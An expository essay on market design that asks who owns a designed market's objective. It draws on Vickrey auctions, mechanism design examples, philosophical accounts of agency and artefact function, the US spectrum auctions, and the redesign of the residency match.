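# Designed Markets and the Ownership of Their Objectives

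## What a designed market is and what it means to own its objective

A designed market is one whose rules someone wrote to bring about a stated kind of outcome. Examples include government auctions of radio spectrum, the clearinghouses that assign new doctors to hospital training posts, the auctions through which search engines sell advertising, and the apps that pair drivers with riders. Market design is the branch of economics that builds and repairs these markets. In *An Invitation to Market Design*, Kominers, Teytelboym and Crawford (2017) describe its subject as the rules that guide transactions and the infrastructure that makes them possible. The infrastructure may be a room, a piece of software or a body of law. The rules may be as simple as "swipe right" to accept a date, or they may fill dozens of pages, as they often do in government procurement.

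A designed market's objective is the quantity or condition that somebody chose its rules to achieve. It is harder to say whose objective it is, because one person may write the rules at another's request, a third may run the market for years and adjust it, and the buyers and sellers have their own purposes. People also talk about what "the market" wants, as if it were another party.

### One auction, three bidders

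A mechanism is a set of rules that fixes what participants may report or bid, and what allocation and payments result. The second-price sealed-bid auction is among the simplest. It is often named after the economist William Vickrey, who analysed it in 1961, although sellers of collectibles had used the format for centuries, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background on the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2020).

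Suppose a seller has one painting and three people want it. It is worth $10,000 to Ana, $7,000 to Ben and $4,000 to Cleo, and each of them knows only their own figure. Each submits one sealed bid. The highest bidder gets the painting and pays the second-highest bid. If all three bid what the painting is worth to them, Ana wins, pays the seller $7,000 and comes out $3,000 ahead. Ben and Cleo pay nothing.

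Ana gains nothing by bidding less than 10, the painting's full value to her, because her bid settles whether she wins but has no effect on the price if she does. *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, by the economists Lawrence Ausubel and Milgrom, puts this point at the centre of its account. Any bid above 7 gets her the painting for 7, so bidding 8 saves her nothing, and a bid below 7 loses her a gain of 3. Ben could win only by bidding more than 10, and he would then pay 10 for something worth 7 to him.

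Let *v* be what the item is worth to a bidder and *p* the highest bid among her rivals. She gains *v* − *p* if she wins and 0 if she loses. A bid of *v* wins when *p* is below *v* and loses when *p* is above *v*, which is what she would want in each case. Bidding *v* therefore earns her the larger of *v* − *p* and 0 whatever her rivals bid, so she doesn't need to know *p*. Any other bid may earn her less but never more. Brown University's *Second-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* (2025), a set of course notes, gives a similar proof. Suppose the painting is worth 10 to Ana. If she bids 8 and Ben bids 9, she misses a painting she could have had for 9. If she bids 12 and somebody else bids 11, she pays 11 for a painting worth 10 to her.

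A strategy is dominant when it is best whatever the others do, and a mechanism is incentive compatible when participants do best by reporting truthfully. The ordinary sealed tender, in which the winner pays her own bid, is not incentive compatible. Ana would gain nothing by bidding her full value of 10, so she would bid less, and how much less would depend on her guess about Ben. If she guessed badly and bid 6 while Ben bid 6.5, the painting would go to the person who valued it less.

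This theorem describes what is best for bidders. It assumes that they know their own values and can see the logic, which some do not, so the rules alone do not guarantee the outcome. In theory, when bidders know their own values, an open auction with rising bids is strategically equivalent to the sealed second-price version, because the sensible plan in both is to bid no more and no less than one's own value. Yet laboratory experiments by Kagel and colleagues in 1987, reviewed by the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, found that people arrived at the best strategy more easily in the open auction.

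### Efficiency, revenue and engagement

Three objectives are common in designed markets. Allocative efficiency is the share of the largest possible gains from trade that is realised. If the painting is worth nothing to the seller, the largest possible gain is 10, so a sale to Ana is 100 per cent efficient and a sale to Ben would be 70 per cent efficient. Revenue is what the seller takes in. Engagement is how many people come to a marketplace, how often they return and how much they do there, and it matters most to online platforms.

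Efficiency can conflict with revenue. A seller with a reserve price (the lowest price at which she will sell) of 8 collects 8 from Ana instead of 7, but if Ana valued the painting at 7.5, the seller would keep a painting she doesn't want. Efficiency can also conflict with engagement. Star ratings and swipes keep people taking part because they require little effort, but Kominers and colleagues point out that such simple devices limit what the marketplace can learn about people's preferences. Revenue can conflict with engagement because a platform that raises its commission earns more on each sale but gives users a reason to leave.

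The first of these conflicts can be severe, as an example from Ausubel and Milgrom shows. They use the general form of Vickrey's auction, which sells several items at once and charges each winner the loss that her winning imposes on the other bidders. In their example, a government offers two spectrum licences. Bidder 1 wants both or nothing and would pay $2 billion for the pair. Bidders 2 and 3 each want one licence and would each pay $2 billion for it. The efficient result gives one licence each to bidders 2 and 3, for a total value of $4 billion. Without bidder 2, the others could get at most $2 billion of value from the two licences. With her there, bidder 3 still gets $2 billion from one licence. Bidder 2 therefore imposes no loss on the others and pays nothing. The same reasoning applies to bidder 3, so the government gives away both licences for free.

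If it had sold the pair as a single block, three bidders would each have been willing to pay $2 billion, and an auction with rising bids would have raised about that much. But half the possible value would have been lost, because only one company could have used the spectrum. Ausubel and Milgrom think the revenue problem rules out Vickrey's general design for most practical uses. They observe that private sellers care about revenue first, and that the public and politicians scrutinise how much even government spectrum sales raise. Someone who cared only about getting the licences to the companies that value them most would not object to low revenue, so whether the auction succeeded depends on whose objective one judges it by.

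A designer may also have other aims. Kominers and colleagues add equity and liquidity, meaning that as many items or posts as possible find a taker. Theorists represent all such aims with a social choice function, a rule that assigns a desired outcome to each possible set of participants' preferences.

### Agents, and a robot that stands bottles upright

Some of the disagreement about ownership is about what can have a goal. The philosopher Philip Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, defines an agent as a system organised to pursue goals, guided by the representations it forms of its surroundings.

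Pettit's example, which he and the philosopher Christian List used in earlier work, is a simple robot whose one goal is to have the glasses, cups and bottles on a table standing upright. When its sensors register a bottle on its side, the robot moves, grips and lifts in whatever way the bottle's size, shape and distance require. It may misjudge a bottle's position in poor light or knock one off the edge, but it is still an agent so long as it gets things right in normal conditions. Pettit contrasts it with the sunflower, which reliably turns to follow the sun but copes with only one slight kind of variation. He thinks it implausible to call the plant an agent. He requires what he calls purposive flexibility, which means behaving differently in different circumstances, each time in the service of the goal.

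Groups of people can meet this standard. Companies, churches and trade unions do, because they have procedures for working out what to do when circumstances change. Bathers who form a human chain to rescue a drowning child do not. They act together and succeed, but nothing in how they are organised determines what they would have done for a child on a crumbling cliff. For human groups, Pettit also requires that members knowingly go along with the parts the group's organisation gives them, even if they do so grudgingly or for want of another job. He allows that a beehive pursues ends without any bee going along with its part in this sense, but he does not think people can form an agent unknowingly.

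Elsewhere Pettit has remarked that a bond market is only a network of traders with their own goals. On his definition, when commentators say that the bond market demands lower deficits, it is the traders who demand them, and nothing organises the traders to pursue a shared end. An auction with a rulebook, a staff and software that reacts to bids is a less obvious case than a market at large, and people who accept Pettit's definition can still disagree about it.

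### Four things "the market's goal" can mean

Someone who says a market has a goal may mean any of four things, and what is true of one can be false of another.

They may mean an effect that the market regularly has. Every second-price auction with a published price reveals the runner-up's bid, so anyone who sees the price in Ana's auction learns that the runner-up bid 7. This happens whether or not anyone wanted it, and Ben may dislike it.

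Or they may mean a function that its maker gave it. If the person who picked the second-price rule did so to place the painting with whoever values it most, then that is what the auction is for, just as a corkscrew is for opening bottles. The auction keeps this function even if Ana misreads the rules and loses. The function also depends on the maker, because another seller could pick the same rule simply to raise money.

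A market can also adjust towards a target. The Incentive Auction, which the US Federal Communications Commission ran between May 2016 and March 2017, bought spectrum back from television stations and sold it to telecoms companies. Kominers and colleagues describe how, in each stage, one round of bidding set what the stations would accept for a given amount of spectrum, and another set what the telecoms companies would pay. If the payments did not cover the costs, the commission reduced the amount of spectrum and the bidding resumed. The payments covered the costs after four stages. Unlike a corkscrew, the auction process responded to a shortfall and continued until it was gone. But a sunflower also corrects its course, so adjustment alone does not show that anything holds the target as its own.

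Finally, they may mean a goal that the market itself holds, as the robot or a company holds one. This is the most demanding sense, because the market must represent its circumstances and adapt its methods to them across many different situations. Whether any market does this is disputed.

### What would count as owning an objective

Ownership here seems to depend on who sets the objective, can change it, acts to restore it when the market misses it, and is accountable for it. It has nothing to do with legal title.

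The charity Feeding America, which distributes donated food to food banks across the United States, illustrates all four. Before 2005 it offered each donation to food banks in an order based on perceived need, and a food bank that received an offer then waited a good while for the next, whether or not it had accepted. Food banks with full refrigerators had to turn down food they would have welcomed a week later, and many others took food they did not especially want because they feared a refusal would look like a lack of need. In 2005, after consulting academics from the University of Chicago, the charity replaced this with daily auctions in which food banks bid "shares", a currency that has value only inside the system. It used first-price auctions, where winners pay their own bids, because the managers found them simpler than second-price auctions. Kominers and colleagues cite an estimate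 by the economist Canice Prendergast that, over the first year, the extra donations the new market took in fed roughly 55,000 more people a day.

The charity set the aim of getting food to those who need it, fairly and without waste. It had the power to change the arrangement and used it. Every day it redistributes the shares that winning bidders have spent, to restore fairness after each round of bidding and keep small food banks from falling behind. Donors and food banks would hold the charity to account if the food went to the wrong places.

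In this case one organisation has all four marks, or very nearly, but often a party has only some of them. Vickrey set out a rule in 1961 but had no power over the sellers who later used versions of it. A company's engineers may be able to change a marketplace's settings in an afternoon without having any say in what the marketplace is for. A regulator may have to answer to a legislature for a result that its own rules made hard to avoid. Who sets, changes and restores an objective is a matter of fact, while who answers for it depends partly on what other people may fairly demand. Writers who weigh the marks differently will name different owners.

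### The candidates

The Incentive Auction is a useful case for laying the candidates out, since different parties played most of the roles.

- The commissioner asks for the rules and sets their aim. Here that was the US government, acting through the Federal Communications Commission, which wanted spectrum moved from broadcasting to mobile services.
- The designer chooses the rules. A team of economists and computer scientists did this with the commission. The economist Shengwu Li holds, in the summary that Kominers and colleagues give, that a designer should optimise for society's preferred objective while keeping "an informed neutrality between reasonable ethical positions" about what that objective ought to be. Kominers and colleagues add that design experts also do, and should, join the public argument over the objective itself.
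- The operator runs the market day to day and may be able to change its rules or settings. The commission did this too. On a commercial platform a single company is usually commissioner and operator at once, and often employs the designers.
- The rules themselves are a candidate for anyone who thinks of an objective as something built into a mechanism, there whoever happens to run it. In the Incentive Auction, a program checked whether a station could move to another channel without undue interference before its price offer fell, and froze the offer if it found no way.
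- The participants have objectives that nobody disputes. Almost 3,000 television stations could decide whether to sell, and those that sold received over $10 billion between them. The telecoms companies wanted national networks and paid $19 billion.
- The market as a whole, meaning rules, software, staff and bidders taken together, might be a system with an end of its own.
- Nobody may own it. On this answer the result comes out of many separate decisions, and to speak of the market's objective is to use a figure of speech.

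## The view that the objective stays with the designer

The people who choose a market's rules have the most obvious claim to its objective. A corkscrew is designed for people who want to open wine, and it has no goal of its own. On this view an auction is also a tool, although people take part in it, and "the market's goal" is shorthand for the goal of whoever chose the rules.

### The goal comes before the rules

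Economists who work on mechanism design, the theory of how to write rules that produce a wanted result, describe their work in much this way. Eric Maskin, who shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics with Leonid Hurwicz and Roger Myerson, calls the theory the "engineering" side of economics in *Mechanism Design* (Maskin, 2007). Most economists take an existing institution and try to explain or predict its results. Maskin starts with the result he wants, asks whether any institution could produce it, and then asks what form that institution would take. In a later piece for young readers, he compares the outcome to a target and the institution to an arrow (Maskin, 2024).

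His main example is an energy authority that must pick one fuel for two consumers. Alice cares about convenience and Bob about safety, and their rankings of the fuels depend on how much weight they give the future. They care mostly about the present in state 1 and a great deal about the future in state 2. The authority wants each of them to get their first or second choice.

| | State 1 | State 2 |
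|---|---|---|
| Alice's ranking | gas, oil, coal, nuclear | nuclear, gas, coal, oil |
| Bob's ranking | nuclear, oil, coal, gas | oil, gas, coal, nuclear |
| What the authority wants | oil | gas |

Alice and Bob know which state they are in, but the authority doesn't, and it can't find out by asking them. Alice prefers gas to oil in both states, so she will always report state 2. Bob prefers oil to gas in both, so he will always report state 1. If the authority flips a coin when they disagree, it gets the right fuel half the time.

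Maskin's solution is a small game. Alice picks Top or Bottom while Bob picks Left or Right. Top and Left give oil, Top and Right give coal, Bottom and Left give nuclear power, and Bottom and Right give gas. In state 1 Bob does better with Left whatever Alice does, since he prefers oil to coal and nuclear power to gas. Alice can work this out, so she picks Top, because she prefers oil to nuclear power. In state 2 Alice does better with Bottom whatever Bob does. Bob expects this and picks Right, because he prefers gas to nuclear power. The authority gets oil in state 1 and gas in state 2, as it wanted.

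As Maskin stresses, Alice and Bob care only about their own preferences. The aim of finding a fuel that both can live with appears nowhere in the four entries. The authority had that aim before the game existed and would have kept it if no game had worked.

Sometimes no game achieves the designer's aim, which makes it clear that the aim is separate from the rules. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, imagines a mediator between one seller and one buyer. The object is worth either $0 or $80 to the seller and either $100 or $20 to the buyer. All four combinations are equally likely, and each trader knows only his or her own value. The mediator wants a sale whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does, which is true in three of the four cases. The natural plan is to ask both for their values and set a price halfway between them, but this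 gives a seller who values the object at $0 a reason to lie. If he tells the truth, he gets $10 or $50, an average of $30. If he says $80, he loses the sale half the time and gets $90 the other half, an average of $45.

Myerson then finds the best plan that treats the two sides alike and gives neither a reason to lie. If both are eager to trade (a $0 seller and a $100 buyer), they trade at $50. If only one is eager, the mediator allows the sale five times in six, at a price that leaves the reluctant party with no gain. An eager seller now expects $33.33 whether he lies or not. Under this plan, the mediator blocks one good trade in nine. Anyone who tried to infer the aim from these rules alone would have to conclude that blocking good trades was part of it. Maskin had already proved in 1977 that no mechanism can achieve certain aims, and those aims can hardly belong to a mechanism's rules.

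The designer does not have to be an expert. According to Maskin, the designer is the government when it provides public goods, usually the seller in an auction, and the framers of the constitution in a national election. When a home buyer and a builder negotiate a contract, they are the designers.

This explains where an objective comes from, but mechanism design offers little help in determining whether it stays there once the market has opened.

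### Where a made thing gets its purpose

Philosophers who write about artefacts have argued over the similar question of what gives a thing its purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on artefacts arranges their accounts by how large a role they give to human intentions.

Karen Neander holds that an artefact's function depends almost entirely on intentions. A bird's wing has its function because of a long history of natural selection, but an artefact gets one as soon as somebody picks it for an effect, believing or hoping that it will have that effect. Someone who hammers in a nail with the heel of her shoe has given the heel that function. John Searle adds that some functions exist only because people collectively accept them. Gold ingots and bitcoin have little in common physically, yet both can be money. Markets seem closer to money than to hammers, since a raised hand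 is a bid only among people who accept the auction's rules. Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas also start from the designer's plan for how people should use an artefact, but they require good reasons to think the plan will work. On their account, wanting an auction to be efficient would not be enough to make efficiency its function.

The main rival is Ruth Millikan's account, on which a thing's function comes from a history of use and reproduction. Can openers are for opening cans because earlier can openers opened cans and people kept making them for that reason. Millikan leaves some room for intentions, since a completely new type of can opener has no predecessors and so takes its function from its maker's purpose, even if it never works. Beth Preston, who builds on Millikan, drops this concession and relies on the history alone.

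Neander's and Millikan's accounts differ about a market that outlives its designers. Maskin's constitutional framers, for example, may have been dead for two centuries. On Neander's account, their choice gave the voting rule its first function, but legislators who keep the rule for their own reasons are also selecting it, and its function can change when their reasons do. On Millikan's account, the function depends on what has kept the rule in use. Suppose the framers chose it to give every region a voice, and other countries copied it because it produced stable majorities. In those countries, its function would be to produce stable majorities, whatever the framers intended.

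Hindriks and Guala (2019), in *The functions of institutions*, attribute two kinds of function to institutions. An institution's etiological function is the effect that explains why it exists and persists, and for institutions in general they take this to be the benefits of cooperation. Its teleological function is the set of values that people want it to secure and use to judge and redesign it. A market might therefore persist because traders gain from it, while reformers judge it by whether it is fair.

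The two accounts will agree for most designed markets, because somebody has to renew the budget and keep the software running, and that person usually has a reason for doing so. They differ when nobody has reviewed the rules for years, or when one market's rules spread to others.

### The marionette and the look-up table

Pettit counts his bottle-lifting robot as an agent, but he excludes two rigged systems that could behave exactly as it does. One is a marionette. A distant controller watches the table and works its limbs, so the goal belongs to the controller. The other runs on a look-up table. Its maker foresaw every position in which a bottle might lie and wrote down the right movement for each. The maker did all the thinking in advance, so the goal is the maker's.

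A fixed auction looks a lot like the look-up table, because its rules settle the outcome for every combination of moves, so whoever runs it needs no judgement of their own. The game Maskin wrote for Alice and Bob is a look-up table with four entries, and Vickrey's auction is a much bigger one. The Nobel committee, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Leonid Hurwicz, Nobel Laureate* (2007), likens a mechanism to "a machine that compiles and processes the received messages".

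The comparison fails in one important respect. Pettit's maker had to know the right action for each situation in order to write it down, but the energy authority did not know the right answer, which comes from Alice and Bob. The authority's table matches fuels to what Alice and Bob do. Two of the four fuels, coal and nuclear power, are there to make the wrong moves unattractive, and the authority never expects to deliver them.

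Hurwicz (2007), in *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, makes this distinction in general terms. Legislation can change the permitted moves and their outcomes, but the traders' preferences, resources and technology are given. The designer can alter what a trader gains from a move only indirectly, by changing the rules. Traders may also break the rules, so Hurwicz spends much of the lecture on who enforces them.

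Someone who holds that the objective stays with the designer can reply that a miller does not make the wind, yet the purpose of the mill is still his. The reply is fair to this extent, since the behaviour that drives a market can come from outside without bringing a new objective with it. But bidders, unlike the wind, study the system they drive. They hire advisers, look for loopholes and lobby for different rules.

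Whether the objective stays with the designer also depends on what counts as the market. If the market is only the rulebook, it is a look-up table and its goal is its author's. If it includes the traders, nobody wrote its behaviour in advance, so Pettit's reason for denying agency to a rigged system does not apply. Denying the market agency would then require another reason, such as the lack of anything that organises the traders towards a common end. It is unclear whether even a thermostat's steady correction towards a set temperature would count as such organisation.

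### Who shaped the US spectrum auctions

According to Priceonomics, the US government handed out rights to the airwaves for decades through hearings and lotteries. It began selling them in 1994. In *FCC Auction Design*, Giberson quotes the economists David Porter and Vernon Smith, who write that economists had long argued auctions would be more efficient, while defenders of the older "public interest" licensing vigorously opposed them.

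In the 1993 law that authorised the sales, Congress gave the Federal Communications Commission several aims. It wanted new services to reach the public quickly, including in rural areas. It wanted competition, and licences spread among many kinds of applicant, including small businesses, rural telephone companies and firms owned by women or members of minority groups. It also wanted the public to recover part of the value of the spectrum, and companies to use the spectrum efficiently and intensively. The law barred the commission from basing a finding of public interest solely or predominantly on expected revenue. Yet Congress passed the law as part of a budget act, and did not specify how to weigh the aims against one another.

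The commission then had to invite formal comments on its proposals and replies to those comments. The telephone companies that planned to bid hired game theorists to write their submissions. Pacific Bell hired Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson, AirTouch hired Preston McAfee, and Bell Atlantic hired Jeremy Bulow and Barry Nalebuff. John McMillan advised the commission, where the economist Evan Kwerel worked on the design.

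The commission chose the simultaneous multiple-round auction, a format close to what Milgrom, Wilson and McAfee had proposed. All the licences are on sale at once, and the sale of every licence stays open until nobody wants to raise any bid. In each round, companies bid on individual licences and then see the highest bid on each. A company that finds one city too expensive can switch to another. An activity rule takes bidding rights away from companies that wait instead of bidding. Morett (2019) notes in *How To Build An Auction Machine* that social scientists designed this auction, unlike the English and Dutch auctions, and that they borrowed features from both and added others, such as allowing bidders to return items they no longer wanted.

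In *Building economic machines* (2001), the philosopher Francesco Guala treats the auctions as engineering and follows them from design through testing to use, with particular attention to game theory and laboratory experiments. Theory alone could not settle the design, because the standard results covered much simpler sales than one with many related licences. Experimenters filled some of the gaps by having people trade under candidate rules. In a later exchange, Guala maintained that theory and experiment together helped show that the chosen format was better than its main rival.

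That exchange was with Edward Nik-Khah. He and the historian of economics Philip Mirowski had challenged the whole story, denying that game theory dictated the format. Nik-Khah uses the commission's archives to argue that commercial funding determined how much economists took part and what they did, and that the economists boast about the results in their own accounts but are coy about how they came about. Much of the dispute concerns package bidding, which lets a company make a single bid for a group of licences. A company that wanted a national network could gain from it, while a regional company such as Pacific Bell could lose its home market to a bid for the whole country. Pacific Bell's economists argued against package bidding, and the commission left it out.

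There was a respectable argument against package bidding. Suppose a national company bids 10 for two licences together, and two local companies value one licence each at 6. The local companies should win because they value the licences at 12 in total. But if each has bid 4, at least one must raise its bid, and each would rather the other did. Economists call this the threshold problem. Laboratory experiments later indicated that a well-designed auction with packages was more efficient and raised more revenue than one without packages when the licences did not fit together in complicated ways, and that the threshold problem did not appear when the small bidders could talk to each other. So the commission may have given up some efficiency, though in real auctions regulators usually forbid bidders to talk.

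The designers have a reasonable defence. Their clients wanted different things and each had its own economists, so a self-serving argument was likely to be criticised in public by economists working for another client. The commission needed rules that would survive a challenge in court, so it had to give reasons tied to the aims in the statute. Kwerel has defended the choice as good policy, because the format gave bidders the information and flexibility to fall back on second choices without being too complicated to run. The designers also do not deny that politics was involved. *Putting auction theory to work* (Milgrom, 2003) opens with sections on the politics behind the auctions and on designing for several goals.

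This answers the charge that the rules were bad better than the charge that they served the bidders. A rule that suited Pacific Bell may also have been the best available, and in that case we cannot tell from the result alone whose objective it served. Future phone users had no game theorists representing them and had to rely on public officials. But both sides of the dispute assume that the objective came from people who shaped the rules, and they disagree only about which people. Even if Mirowski and Nik-Khah are right, the auction still served the objective of some of those people.

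The later history of the auctions is harder to reconcile with this view. They have raised more than $100 billion for the US Treasury, and governments around the world have adopted the idea. Guala calls them one of the few widely copied cases of economic engineering, and Morett writes that people hailed the large revenue as proof of success. If other governments copied the format because it raised money, then on Millikan's account raising money is the function of the copies, regardless of what Congress wrote in its statute or what Milgrom and Wilson intended. On Neander's account, the function of each copy depends on what the finance ministry hoped it would do, which in many cases was probably also to raise money.

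### When the people behind a market want different things

"The designer" is therefore too simple a name for the owner of the objective. A chapter of *Doing Things with Things*, a book on the design and use of everyday objects, points out that designers ask users for advice and users demand changes, so anyone who derives function from intention needs an account of intentions that several people share. It is doubtful that those involved in the spectrum auctions shared an intention, since Congress had a list of objectives, the commission had to make the auction work, and the companies wanted licences.

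One answer is that the objective belongs to whoever has the authority to set it. The columnist Mihir Sharma argues that setting goals is the task of regulators and politicians, not economists, and complains that the early academic work on auctions simply assumed a goal, the sum of state revenue and consumer surplus. He attributes South Africa's three failed auctions between 2010 and 2017 to regulators' attempts to use them for the government's wider aim of economic inclusion. The government was entitled to want inclusion, even if a designer who cared only about revenue might call the auctions badly designed. The fault lay in rules that could not deliver inclusion. But authority alone does not settle the objective, because politicians seldom specify it fully. When Congress lists four aims without weights, whoever decides how much revenue to give up to help small businesses is setting part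 of the objective too.

It seems better to assign objectives rule by rule. The commission gave small businesses discounts on their bids to spread licences around, and it kept all the licences open at once so that they would end up with the companies that valued them most. Each rule then takes its purpose from whoever had the power to adopt it and chose it, so the auction as a whole has several purposes. Someone who runs a market for a wage need not share its aims, and Myerson remarks that officials fulfil their responsibilities only as long as they expect to benefit. But an operator who changes a rule for a reason of their own becomes the designer of that rule. *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (Auctionomics, 2025) reports that Auctionomics, the auction firm Milgrom co-founded, joined another company, OneChronos, in 2025 to launch an auction market for computing power. If the two companies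 ever want different things from that market, the purpose of each rule will depend on which of them can change it.

This answer is hard to accept when an adviser has a hidden motive. Suppose a company's economist recommends a rule because it will help the company, and the regulator adopts it, sincerely believing it is efficient. On this view, the rule's purpose is efficiency, because the regulator chose it and the economist only recommended it. If the rule then enriches the company and wastes spectrum, that has to count as a malfunction, even though the rule is doing what the economist intended. Critics like Nik-Khah can fairly object that this assigns the objective to the party who understood the rule least.

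## Economists as engineers: the residency match and kidney exchange

A suspicion that an adviser has a hidden motive is easier to check when the adviser works for the market's operator and publishes findings along the way. Alvin Roth's *The Economist as Engineer* (2002) describes how, in 1995, the organisation that places new American doctors in hospital training posts hired him to redesign its matching procedure. He posted interim reports on a web page, and the organisation kept the final decision.

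Roth, who later shared a Nobel prize for this line of work, argues that economists who design markets have to work as engineers do. The simplest theory of a suspension bridge has perfectly rigid beams and no force except gravity. A real bridge is also subject to wind, water and soft ground, and engineers study their effects with physical and computer models because they can't work them out from equations alone. Market designers likewise need laboratory experiments and computation to find out how much the complications left out of a simple theory matter. They also work fast, with only about a year passing between the commission and the delivery of a design in each of the three markets Roth discusses (for new doctors, radio spectrum and electricity).

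Roth compares economists to engineers, who don't usually decide where a road should go. The comparison suggests that the client chooses the objective and the economist chooses the means, but in the markets for doctors and kidneys it has been hard to separate the two.

### The market that unravelled

American hospitals began taking on medical graduates as interns, now called residents, around 1900. At first they hired students close to graduation. But a hospital could get ahead of its rivals by making its offers a little earlier, and by the 1940s hospitals were hiring students two years before they graduated. This was too early for hospitals to know how the students would perform, or for students to have seen enough clinical medicine to know what they wanted to do. Economists call this shift toward earlier offers unravelling.

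In 1945 the medical schools agreed to withhold transcripts and references until a set date. Hiring returned to the final year of medical school, but a student with one offer and a place on the waiting list for a better job would now hold out as long as possible, so the waiting lists hardly moved until just before the deadline. Hospitals whose first offers were rejected found that their next candidates had already accepted other jobs. Hospitals began to demand immediate answers, sometimes in the same phone call as the offer. Students accepted jobs in haste, and some later backed out.

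The associations of hospitals, students and schools responded in the early 1950s by setting up a clearinghouse, known today as the National Resident Matching Program (NRMP). Applicants still apply and go to interviews. Afterwards they rank the hospitals, the hospitals rank the applicants they have interviewed, and both send their lists to the clearinghouse, where an algorithm turns them into matches. Until the 1970s, the clearinghouse filled over 95 per cent of posts.

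### Who proposes

The algorithm is a form of deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described in 1962, about ten years after the doctors had begun using an equivalent. One side proposes, starting at the top of its lists. The other side holds the best proposals it has had so far, up to its number of places, and rejects the rest. Anyone rejected proposes to the next name on their list. The matches become final when nobody has any proposals left to make. The clearinghouse does this on paper or by computer, so nobody has to answer an offer before seeing the alternatives.

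Suppose two applicants, A and B, want jobs at two hospitals, X and Y, which have one post each. A prefers X and B prefers Y, while X prefers B and Y prefers A. If the applicants propose, A applies to X and B applies to Y. Each hospital receives one application and holds it, so the procedure stops. Both applicants get their first choice and both hospitals get their second. If the hospitals propose, X makes an offer to B and Y makes one to A. Neither applicant has another offer, so both accept, and the hospitals get their first choice and the applicants their second.

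Both results are stable, meaning that no applicant and hospital would both prefer each other to their assigned matches. When the applicants propose, X would like to swap A for B, but B is happy at Y. When the hospitals propose, A would like to move to X, but X is happy with B. In larger markets of this simple kind, too, the side that proposes gets its best stable match and the other side gets its worst stable match. A designer who has settled on stability therefore still has to choose which side to favour, and in this example one line of the program determines the outcome for everyone.

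The choice also affects who has reason to lie. Suppose the hospitals propose and A leaves Y off her list. Y's offer to her fails, so Y makes an offer to B. B prefers Y and drops X, which then offers A the job she wanted. If she has guessed wrong about the other lists, though, she may end up with no job. When applicants propose, no applicant can gain by misreporting her preferences. Roth proved that no procedure can guarantee a stable match and also make honest ranking the best strategy for both sides.

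### Why insist on stability

Stability is an objective that somebody has to choose, and Roth defends it mainly as a means of keeping the market from unraveling again. An applicant and a hospital that prefer each other to their assigned matches have a reason to bypass the clearinghouse, and the market unravels if enough of them do. An applicant who gets her third choice needs to call only her first two choices to find out whether she could do better.

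Roth's best evidence comes from Britain, where regions of the National Health Service set up clearinghouses with different algorithms. The two stable ones, in Edinburgh and Cardiff, lasted. Of the six unstable ones, including an earlier attempt in Edinburgh, four collapsed. Newcastle's method multiplied the ranks that an applicant and a hospital gave each other and made the matches with the lowest products first. A hospital and an applicant who ranked each other fourth scored 16, so the hospital might be matched with its fifteenth choice if that applicant had ranked it first, for a score of 15. The two unstable survivors, at Cambridge and the London Hospital, were the smallest markets, and each placed the graduates of a single medical school in its own teaching hospitals.

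Since regions differ in many ways, John Kagel and Roth compared the Edinburgh and Newcastle algorithms in a laboratory. Six people played firms and six played workers. A pair could match early, but each of them lost $1 for matching one period early and $2 for two. In the first ten markets, which had no clearinghouse, many matched early despite the cost. For the next fifteen, the experimenters added one of the two algorithms to match anyone still unmatched in the final period. The choice of algorithm made little difference in the first five of these markets, but by the last five, early matching had fallen under Edinburgh's algorithm and not under Newcastle's.

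The evidence is good, but it doesn't show that stability should outrank everything else a client wants. In *Market Design and Maintenance*, Roth (2023) recalls medical administrators telling him that a new algorithm ought to help rural hospitals, which often had empty posts and relied on graduates of foreign medical schools. He could confidently tell them this was impossible, because he had proved in 1986 that every stable matching in a simple market fills the same posts, and that a hospital with vacancies gets exactly the same people in all of them. But the theorem shows only that no algorithm can help rural hospitals and still produce stable matchings. Roth's answer therefore assumed that one of the profession's aims, stability, came before another, helping rural hospitals.

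### Couples and the redesign

In the 1950s virtually all medical students were men. By the mid-1990s about 1,000 of the more than 20,000 applicants each year were in couples looking for two jobs near each other. The NRMP had at first asked each couple to name a "leading member". It matched that person in the usual way and then looked for a nearby job for the other. A couple could therefore end up with one good job and one bad one in Boston even if two hospitals in New York would have hired them. Many couples found jobs outside the match until the NRMP let them rank pairs of jobs.

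Letting couples rank pairs of jobs brought them back to the match, but it can make a stable matching impossible. Suppose hospitals X and Y have one post each. Dan and Eve, a couple, will accept only Dan at X together with Eve at Y. Finn prefers X to Y. X prefers Dan to Finn, while Y prefers Finn to Eve. No matching is then stable. If the couple get both posts, Finn has no job and Y would rather have him than Eve. If Finn goes to Y, X is empty, and he and X would rather have each other. If Finn goes to X, Y is empty, and both hospitals would rather take the couple.

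Meanwhile, students had learned enough matching theory to complain that the NRMP's algorithm, in which hospitals proposed, favoured the hospitals and rewarded gaming. After student associations and Ralph Nader's group Public Citizen took up the complaint, the NRMP's board commissioned Roth. *How to Build an Institution* (van Basshuysen, 2020) reports that the board set three goals. Applicants and hospitals should have reason to stick to their matches, the matches should favour applicants as far as possible, and there should be less room for strategy. Matching theory already had a formal version of each: stability, applicants proposing, and honest lists as the best strategy. Van Basshuysen argues that models are useful partly because they make policy goals precise in this way, but that designers then have to test whether the formal version matches what the policymaker wanted.

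Roth worked with Elliott Peranson, whose company had run the match's software since 1985. Their algorithm starts with single applicants proposing and then adds the couples. When a couple's move leaves a hospital wanting an applicant it rejected earlier, the algorithm goes back and fixes the resulting instability. They had no proof that it would always find a stable matching, but it did so in every year's data they tried.

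They also ran the lists from five past matches both ways to see how much the choice of proposer mattered.

| Year | Applicants | Got a different result | Preferred the result when applicants propose | Preferred the result when hospitals propose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 20,071 | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| 1993 | 20,916 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| 1994 | 22,353 | 20 | 11 | 9 |
| 1995 | 22,937 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| 1996 | 24,749 | 21 | 12 | 9 |

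Which side proposes decided everything for A and B, but it changed the results of only 91 of about 111,000 applicants. Of those 91, 26 did worse when applicants proposed, which could not happen in a simple market. Roth and Peranson attributed the small numbers to interviews, since applicants rank only the places that have interviewed them, and the vast majority ranked fewer than 15. In simulations with 500 employers, where preferences were unrelated and everyone ranked every option, changing which side proposed changed the results of more than 90 per cent of workers.

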